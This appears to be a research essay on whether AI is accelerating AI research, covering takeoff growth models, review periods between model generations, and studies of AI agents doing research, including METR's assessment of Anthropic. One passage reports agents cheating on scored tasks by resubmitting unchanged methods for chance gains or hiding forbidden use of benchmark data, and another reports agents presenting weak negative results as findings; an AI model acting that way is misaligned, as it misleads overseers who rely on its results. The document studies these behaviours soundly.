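The sharpest rise they found was in software vulnerabilities. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August, and AI had found at least 18 of these. Microsoft was disclosing vulnerabilities at about two and a half times its 2025 rate. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45 per cent more known vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more that attackers were known to have exploited. The gap may narrow, because exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure.

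Algorithms, the field closest to AI research, showed no clear acceleration. Programmers compete, for example, to train a small language model called nanoGPT as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. The training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but the five improvements credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that reduction. The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, also without speeding up.

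METR suggests several explanations for the difference between fields, including how hard the problems are for AI and how good the records are. Two others involve company policy. For example, Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of one model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but limited how much its public Fable 5 model would help with developing advanced AI. Companies also have good reason to keep better training methods secret. The flat public record is therefore poor evidence against step 2 of the takeoff argument, in which feedback accelerates AI progress. Measurements from inside companies such as Anthropic are more direct evidence about that step.

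In mathematics, METR found a likely acceleration that was hard to measure. The number of new papers is a bad guide. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers had become more numerous but did not seem to contain more results each. Lists of open problems are better, though their dates can mislead. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collected Paul Erdős's problems on a website and worked out what the unclear ones should mean (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed status from open to solved, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier without anyone updating the list. Bloom's work also gave AI systems many clearly stated problems to attempt.

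### Solved problems and underlying ability

The evidence from mathematics became much stronger within months. METR had considered the seven Millennium Prize Problems too few to reveal a trend, since only one had been solved by August. By the end of November, mathematicians using AI had announced solutions to two more (Pagel 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the broadest count, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

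Under AI Impacts' method, the latest six months brought at least 34 extra years of progress at the old rate if fewer than 32 such problems were solved in the 34 years to 2025. The figure is larger using the baseline in AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which estimates that half of all notable conjectures are settled within about 100 years. At that pace, settling 32 out of 100 would take about 56 years. Either way, this is a moderate jump by the group's definition, and a rare one for a quantity that many talented people were already trying hard to increase.

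AI's mathematical ability did not necessarily jump by the same amount. The number of results depends on how many problems people give a model as well as how often it succeeds. In October 2026 OpenAI published 372 results on a single day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly 9 per cent, at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Suppose that an earlier model would have succeeded on 3 per cent and that OpenAI had given it only 400 problems. The number of results would then have risen from 12 to 372, although the success rate had only about tripled.

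Like an ocean crossing, a proof adds to the count only when it is complete, so a model can improve steadily for years without visible results and then become able to solve many problems at about the same time. But the improvement was real and fairly general. Only 21 per cent of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which a model might find by searching through many cases, and djbinder also found no sign that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

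The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use outside mathematics for any of the 372 results. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he nevertheless expects that people who understood the new ideas would find some.

More direct measures of ability show faster progress without such a dramatic break. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares how well different curves predict later scores on four measures. Three show strong evidence that progress accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One of the three is METR's time horizon, which measures how long skilled people take to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

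The measures give different results for the most recent months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Epoch AI's index with one from Anthropic. His best guess is that Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics, and Anthropic's on coding and long independent tasks. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because he thinks a model that can write and test software by itself is more likely to start a feedback loop in AI research than one that can prove theorems.

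## Growth models of an intelligence explosion and where institutions enter them

We can tell from recent results that AI research has sped up, but not whether it will keep speeding up once AI does most of the research. Economists study this question, which is step 2 of the takeoff argument, by comparing how much research the next improvement takes with how much extra research that improvement makes possible. Investors, companies and governments influence both quantities.

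### The basic model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a simple version in their 2025 analysis for Forethought. They assume that AI does all AI research and that the stock of computer chips stays fixed, so only software can improve. Let A be the level of AI software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or produce the equivalent amount of useful thought. Research effort per month is therefore proportional to A.

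Improvements also get harder to find. The returns to research, r, tell us how much harder: r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It follows that the cumulative effort required to reach level A grows as A^(1/r). Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to supply it. So each doubling takes

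2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, this ratio is less than 1 and progress speeds up. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Length of each doubling | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times the last | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | About 20 months |
| 1 | Same as the last | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times the last | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | Almost 27 years |

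Ten doublings make a roughly thousandfold improvement. With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would take only about 20.5 months, so in the model A becomes infinite at that point. Mathematicians call this a finite-time blow-up. Hardly anyone expects it to literally happen, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats it as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then.

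When r is below 1, progress slows over time, but it can be fast at first. Eth and Davidson think the first doubling after full automation might take only a month, because so many AI researchers would be at work. With r = 0.7, software would then improve about thirtyfold in a year, which they compare very roughly to the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems, including gains from more and better chips. So if r is below 1, there would be no runaway process, but AI could still progress at today's pace for another year or so, starting from far more capable systems.

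### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson judge that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, a compromise between estimates for language models of about eight months for training and about four for running them. They use the number of researchers as a proxy for effort and conclude that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

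The evidence is weaker than that conclusion may suggest. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and found ranges on both sides of 1. They considered an explosion plausible but described their measures of research effort and software progress as very imperfect.

The value of r depends heavily on how software progress is measured. If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates of software progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort triples each year, the lowest estimate makes r about 0.4 and the highest makes it about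 2.1. The estimates differ partly because the lowest covers only the first stage of training for small models, while the highest covers every stage. The paper uses a middle estimate of threefold a year, which makes r almost exactly 1.

Even if the true value is above 1, it is unclear how long an explosion could last. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that there is about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into one. These figures cover software alone, so more chips would bring further progress.

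### Chips, training time and the last human tasks

In the basic model, AI researchers need chips only to think, but in practice they also need them to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If the number of AI researchers rose a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher could run only a thousandth as many experiments.

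How much this would slow progress depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. A huge research staff might design better tests and try them on small models, or it might spend most of its time waiting for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. An AI company could learn much more by randomly varying how much staff and computing power each of its teams gets, although this would be expensive.

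Eth and Davidson reply that better software has reduced the computing power experiments need in the past, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of them. But some software improvements may help only in very large training runs. Research that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. With a fixed supply of chips, such improvements would eventually run out. Perhaps, though, researchers found so many of them because they expected more chips each year, and would otherwise have looked for different ones.

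Training also takes time, often months. Eth and Davidson expect training runs to get shorter, because more efficient software lets a company train an equally good model sooner. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to save time has less of it left to improve the model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also points out that ways of improving AI take very different amounts of time. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around itself in seconds, better pretraining takes months, and the next generation of chipmaking machines could take decades. The fastest methods affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably yield little more unless the slower ones advanced too.

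Finally, AI may not be able to do every research task. If it could speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit and the remaining tenth not at all, the whole process could become at most ten times faster. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this arithmetic to argue against explosive growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Eth and Davidson point out that if AI did 95 per cent of the tasks, human researchers could all move to the last 5 per cent, which would then get twenty times as much human attention. Research as a whole could then speed up at most twentyfold. But even a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of progress each year, which could easily be too fast for institutions.

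### How strong the feedback is now

Eth and Davidson's model describes a time when people no longer do any of the research. Cunningham and colleagues worked out a condition that also applies while people are still involved. Progress in software sustains its own acceleration, without more staff or chips, if

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software) > 1.

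Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Under full automation, doubling software doubles research effort, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. At present, their product is less than 1 because AI supplies only part of the research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with Epoch AI's index. They took r to be about 1 and estimated the last term from how scores on the index rise with computing power. On these estimates, the condition holds if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still in doubt. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, or 9 per cent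 more productive per point. Even at that figure, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, the feedback has only about 60 per cent of the strength required.

Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer who predicted the fall in the price of solar power, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses the same model and concludes that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger. With the other values unchanged, this would mean that AI had raised research productivity by only about 30 to 60 per cent over those 16 points. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research are therefore crucial to this disagreement. Naam still expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of other technologies, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

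We cannot tell from either estimate what will happen when AI does much more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues think research effort is becoming more responsive to AI capability, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them called the calculation very loose. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay, doubts that the debate matters much in practice, because AI is improving so quickly that it will probably surpass people at most things with or without an explosion.

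Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, training would still need half as much as before, and further progress would depend on people improving the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. They therefore consider near-term acceleration more likely in a few narrow abilities than across the whole economy, although a narrow system might discover a method that works much more widely.

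### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

A steep rise in benchmark scores is poor evidence of an explosion, because money alone can produce it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the two with a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly a small gain in AI ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing, review and everything else between an idea and a new model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, each small gain leads to a larger one in the next round of development. For Eth and Davidson's model, this formula gives R = r.

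The formula does not include the size of the research budget. In Burtsev's basic model, doubling a company's chips and staff would speed up progress but would not make a fizzling process self-amplifying. Having fewer chips and staff would likewise slow a self-amplifying process without making it fizzle, so a process may already be self-amplifying while progress still looks ordinary.

AI progress can feed on itself across several companies even if it would die out at each one alone. Suppose that an improvement worth 1 at either of two companies leads to a further improvement worth 0.6 at the same company and one worth 0.5 at its rival, which reads its papers and hires its staff. At a company working alone, each round of improvement would be only 0.6 times the size of the last, so progress would die out. If both companies start with an improvement worth 1, each gains 1.1 in the next round,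 and the improvements keep growing. Whether progress feeds on itself therefore depends partly on how freely ideas move between companies, which in turn depends on secrecy, employment contracts and publishing norms.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad doubts that artificial intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude beyond the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs very strong evidence. His reasons for doubt include bottlenecks, physical limits, good ideas becoming harder to find, and the weak effect of computing power on performance.

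Moore's law is one of his examples of ideas getting harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold, so companies needed about eighteen times as much research to keep the same pace. But the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times in those years, while research rose by just over four doublings, which makes r about 5. If better chips had done the research, falling productivity would not have prevented an explosion. The comparison is generous to proponents of takeoff, because the industry also needed ever more expensive factories, but it shows that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1.

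Thorstad argues more convincingly that a high growth rate may not last. In 1960, researchers fitted world population to an accelerating curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Similarly, we could infer little from an r of 2 today about r after a thousandfold improvement. Thorstad makes this objection to Chalmers, who had pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the early history of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

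*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Whether growth blows up depends on how progress relates to ability over the whole range of ability, so measurements over part of that range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Sceptics therefore can't rule one out by pointing to weak feedback today.

Thorstad's argument about computing power relies on the observation that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and similar tasks. But Elo chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in a program's rating multiplies its odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor each year. We can therefore describe the same progress as linear or exponential. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it also makes it harder to say what exponential growth in intelligence would be.

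His case is strong against confident predictions of godlike machines but much weaker against a burst that compresses three years of progress into one. Such a burst would not need ideas to keep coming at the same rate for very long, and it might end while physical limits were still far away. It could be enough for step 3 of the takeoff argument, in which progress outruns institutional response.

### The inputs that people decide

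Good's original argument was about a machine that designs a better machine. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) object that this focuses too much on individual minds. They distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from what they call techne, a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as tools. Human intelligence has hardly changed over historical time, while human techne has improved enormously. They argue that techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does, so machines would probably overtake people gradually and human organisations could keep control of them.

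Their distinction fits social shaping theory well. An AI system that does research relies on chips, data, electricity and software that thousands of people made, and even a brilliant system would achieve little without them. But AI companies supply these things, so AI does not have to build its techne from nothing as humanity did. A society's technical capacity as a whole could also accelerate. The growth models above mostly describe this possibility, since they concern an industry and its equipment more than a single mind.

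Money is the easiest input to measure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Dafoe co-wrote, divides the growth in effective computing power into three factors. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Multiplied together, these give roughly elevenfold growth a year. If investors held their spending constant, the other two factors would still give about 4.5-fold growth a year, as long as they did not slow too. They might slow, because companies use the same money to run experiments and hire researchers.

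Slow adoption can reduce the money available for chips, because customers help pay for the next generation of AI. But for now, AI companies depend mainly on outside investment, so investors' expectations matter more than current sales. Investment also cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

Chips need buildings and electricity, and local people can object to both. According to figures from The Economist, opponents in the United States forced the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite these figures, think political and social barriers could stop a self-sustaining acceleration even if it were technically possible. So residents who object to noise or higher electricity bills may slow AI research even if they have no view on it. But Eth and Davidson warn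 that rules based on computing power could quickly become outdated in a software explosion.

The basic model assumes a further input, permission to automate. Cunningham and colleagues separate automatability, meaning that AI could do the research as well and as cheaply as people, from actual automation, which regulation or slow adoption might delay. Companies are already deciding whether to automate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves", but adds that full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. Rivalry puts a company that holds back alone at a disadvantage, as we would expect from Dafoe's thesis, but the models represent the decision as a number that people can change.

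### A one-month review between generations

Governments and companies can also decide how long to examine one generation of AI before using it to build the next. With r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, the first ten doublings in software take about 20 months. If each doubling must pass a one-month review, during which research stops, they take about 30 months.

The review also makes growth eventually exponential. The research time for each doubling still shrinks towards zero, but the review time does not, so each doubling eventually takes about a month and A never becomes infinite. Without review, A would become infinite about 20.5 months after the start. By then, software under review has completed only four doublings, a sixteenfold improvement.

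| Case, with r = 2 | Time for ten doublings | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20 months | Falls towards zero |
| One-month review per doubling | 30 months | One month |
| Half as many chips | 40 months | Falls towards zero |
| Half as many chips and a one-month review | 50 months | One month |
| Three-month review per doubling | 50 months | Three months |

Halving the number of chips makes each doubling take twice as much research time but does not remove the blow-up. It still slows progress more than the one-month review does for about the first twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement. The review may therefore do less in the period that matters most, even though it looks better in the very long run.

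Even under the one-month review, software that doubles every month improves about 4,000-fold in a year, compared with fourfold at the original pace. Institutions can therefore slow growth from an impossible curve to a possible one that they may still be unable to keep up with.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves, without relying on these numbers, that growth of this kind cannot become infinite in a finite time if each trip around the feedback loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, however large the improvement from each trip. Burtsev similarly finds that when research is almost instantaneous, an extra gain can multiply by at most R in each development cycle, so a company can amplify it faster only by shortening the cycle.

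The rule's effect depends on how it defines a generation. If companies had to wait a month between models, whatever the size of the improvement, they could make each advance much larger than the last. Growth could then be faster than exponential, although it still would not become infinite in finite time. Larger steps would also leave fewer chances to learn from systems of intermediate ability. A review after each doubling avoids this, but only if somebody can tell when software has doubled, and the estimates of r show how hard that is to measure.

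The review must also come before a company uses the new system for research. If it came only before public release, the company could continue the loop internally while reviewers examined an outdated model. The rule also would not work as intended if one country applied it and a close rival did not. Some proposals for speed limits on AI try to deal with these problems.

Eth and Davidson consider how people might hold progress to a steady exponential without planning to. They compare this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions as infections rose and lifted them as infections fell, which kept the reproduction number near 1 for long periods in many countries. People might likewise put up barriers when AI progress felt too fast and remove them when it felt too slow. To keep the doubling time at six months with r = 2, they would have to lengthen the review after every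 doubling, from nothing at first to more than five and a half months by the tenth. By then the research for each doubling would take only about eight days, and anyone who skipped the review would gain far more than at the start.

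## Tests and observations of AI doing AI research

How strongly AI progress feeds on itself depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. Some researchers have tested this by giving research problems to AI agents, systems that work through long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. Others have gone into AI companies to observe. In 2026, agents did poorly at open-ended research in most of the tests, but outside observers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI.

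### Agents on unanswered research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called a shadow evaluation. The test gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

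The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had started in much the same direction as the authors. They then tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

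The agents also handled criticism badly. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get regular reviews from other AI systems. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and the reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents added caveats to their papers and continued in the same direction instead of using the criticism to design better studies.

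Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues accept this but think the papers were too poor for bias to explain the result. When they repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the results describe agents from the summer of 2026.

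In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents also chose what to study. Two AI reviewers gave the five resulting papers good marks for correctness (averaging 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) but lower ones for novelty (3.0 and 2.2) and generality (2.6 and 2.0). In 19 of 20 reviews, they thought a reader could partly predict the main answer from the design of the study. Here too, the agents carried out the work more competently than they planned it, although marks from an AI reviewer are weaker evidence than marks from an expert.

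### Agents on problems with a score

Agents do far better when a computer can grade each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten known failures in small AI models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents running on Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the model's scores on several benchmarks and tried again. The agents could also build on each other's findings.

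For all ten failures, the agents' best method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method, and received ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

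Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test or revise their ideas. The agents' winning method was the best of about 150, so luck probably explains part of its lead. For three of the seven failures, no human idea raised the scores without damaging the model's general abilities. Many of these ideas might have worked after a few rounds of revision.

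But agents can revise their work more cheaply than researchers can. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would receive for eight hours.

The agents also had to be monitored for cheating. Chen and colleagues detected it in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others had hidden a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data.

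### Judging which research is worth doing

A company cannot test every idea at full scale, so it needs people or machines that can tell which ideas are promising, an ability researchers often call taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' judgements on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans.

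When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A model that guessed on 92 pairs could easily score between 40 and 60 per cent, so the differences between models mean little. But the newer models' lack of improvement on this test is striking, because they have improved so fast on most others.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) examines taste on a much larger scale. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and the study compares these with papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose similar topics and methods to the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Resemblance to other people's work is a doubtful measure of taste, because a brilliant proposal might resemble no one else's. But experts who did not know which ideas came from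 AI gave the lowest marks to proposals that no human paper resembled, which suggests that these proposals were weak rather than opportunities that people had missed.

### How much faster people work with AI

An agent with poor taste can still help a researcher with good taste. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

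That result does not apply to current tools. In February 2026 METR wrote that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year before, but that its new data were only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably affected who took part, and it could not reliably measure how long a task took when somebody was running several agents at once.

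The trial is still good reason to distrust people's own estimates. In a later METR survey, people typically reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected such a gap. When AI makes a task easy, people may do it even if they would not have bothered before, and this extra work is worth less than the time it would once have taken.

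AI companies have published more dramatic figures. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page safety document for GPT-5.6 Sol does not mention this.

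Anthropic's claim that AI made its staff four times as productive also met with doubt. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the claim is very unlikely to be literally true. AI would have to be as useful as getting four hours of work from every employee for each hour they spent, including time in meetings and thinking as well as coding.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

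METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of research at an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

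The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and tests on a single scale. A model's score reflects the difficulty of the tests it can pass, so the index can compare models that took different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The Associated Press quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

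The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or its models may be less tuned to public benchmarks than its competitors' are.

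METR also considered evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. If the causes simply add up, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. METR thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told it that hiring was probably the main cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

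The various figures for AI's effect on research differ so much partly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task for experienced programmers, early 2025 | 19 per cent longer with AI | Randomised trial by METR |
| Value of people's own work, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | METR survey |
| Code merged per day at Anthropic, spring 2026 | 8 times the 2021–24 level | Company records |
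| Anthropic staff's speed at their own work, October 2026 | 12 times | Informal staff polls |
| Anthropic's benchmark progress since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR's analysis of company data |

### Other explanations for the faster progress

The pseudonymous *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation of the same curve. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited that change to AI agents. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from training models to reason at length, but a year later than OpenAI. If so, its acceleration would be partly catching up, which might also explain why METR's estimate falls when it includes other developers.

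Alternatively, one unusually good model, Mythos, may make the trend look steeper than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump fits the data quite well if progress afterwards is also 1.63 times as fast as before.

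Given these explanations, we should attribute less of the acceleration to AI, but still some of it. METR judged that other factors mattered most at first and that AI was mainly responsible by October 2026. Some of the evidence for that judgement is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how well it answers nostalgebraist's objection.

### Why the tests and observations seem to clash

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could complete a research project by itself, whereas METR assessed how fast a company could improve its models when skilled people used AI throughout their work. An agent that failed the shadow evaluation completely could still do a week's programming for its user in an afternoon.

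According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried many more. The researcher still decided what to try and what the results meant, the parts of the work that the agents in the shadow evaluations did worst.

On well-specified tasks, an agent can also make up for poor judgement by trying many times. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, an agent with a bad idea got a low score within about an hour and could move on. An agent working on an open-ended question gets no such signal and must decide for itself whether a negative result means that the hypothesis is wrong, the dataset is too small or the question is badly posed.

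As METR acknowledged, its benchmark figures mostly concern tasks with clear answers, so the figures could rise rapidly even if agents made little progress on open-ended research. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

### Partial automation

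In November 2026 the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio criticised the idea that AI is improving itself, arguing that people still supply the signals and the goals. The experiments by Chen and colleagues support his argument. People chose the ten failures, selected and checked the benchmarks, set the time limits and defined cheating. The agents searched for a better method after people had put the problem in a form they could search.

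Salvaggio's point is a good reason not to describe current AI as an independent inventor, but the takeoff argument does not require it to be one. If AI does only part of the research, and that part used to take most of the time, better AI will still arrive sooner and will then help more. METR had made a similar criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Anthropic's models could not fully automate research. METR said the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

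In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much help researchers must be getting if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She treats progress as the sum of growth in training computing power, c, and growth in the efficiency of algorithms, s. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, algorithmic growth must rise from s to 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times its earlier rate, or 3 times if c and s were equal. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

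Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI assistance does not provide. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, she suggests about 10 times as much. If labour accounted for two-thirds of research progress instead of half, the range of 4 to 9 times would fall to about 3 to 5.

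Cotra notes that her figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up in the staff polls, but METR considered those polls very loose evidence. Her calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it cannot be evidence for that claim.

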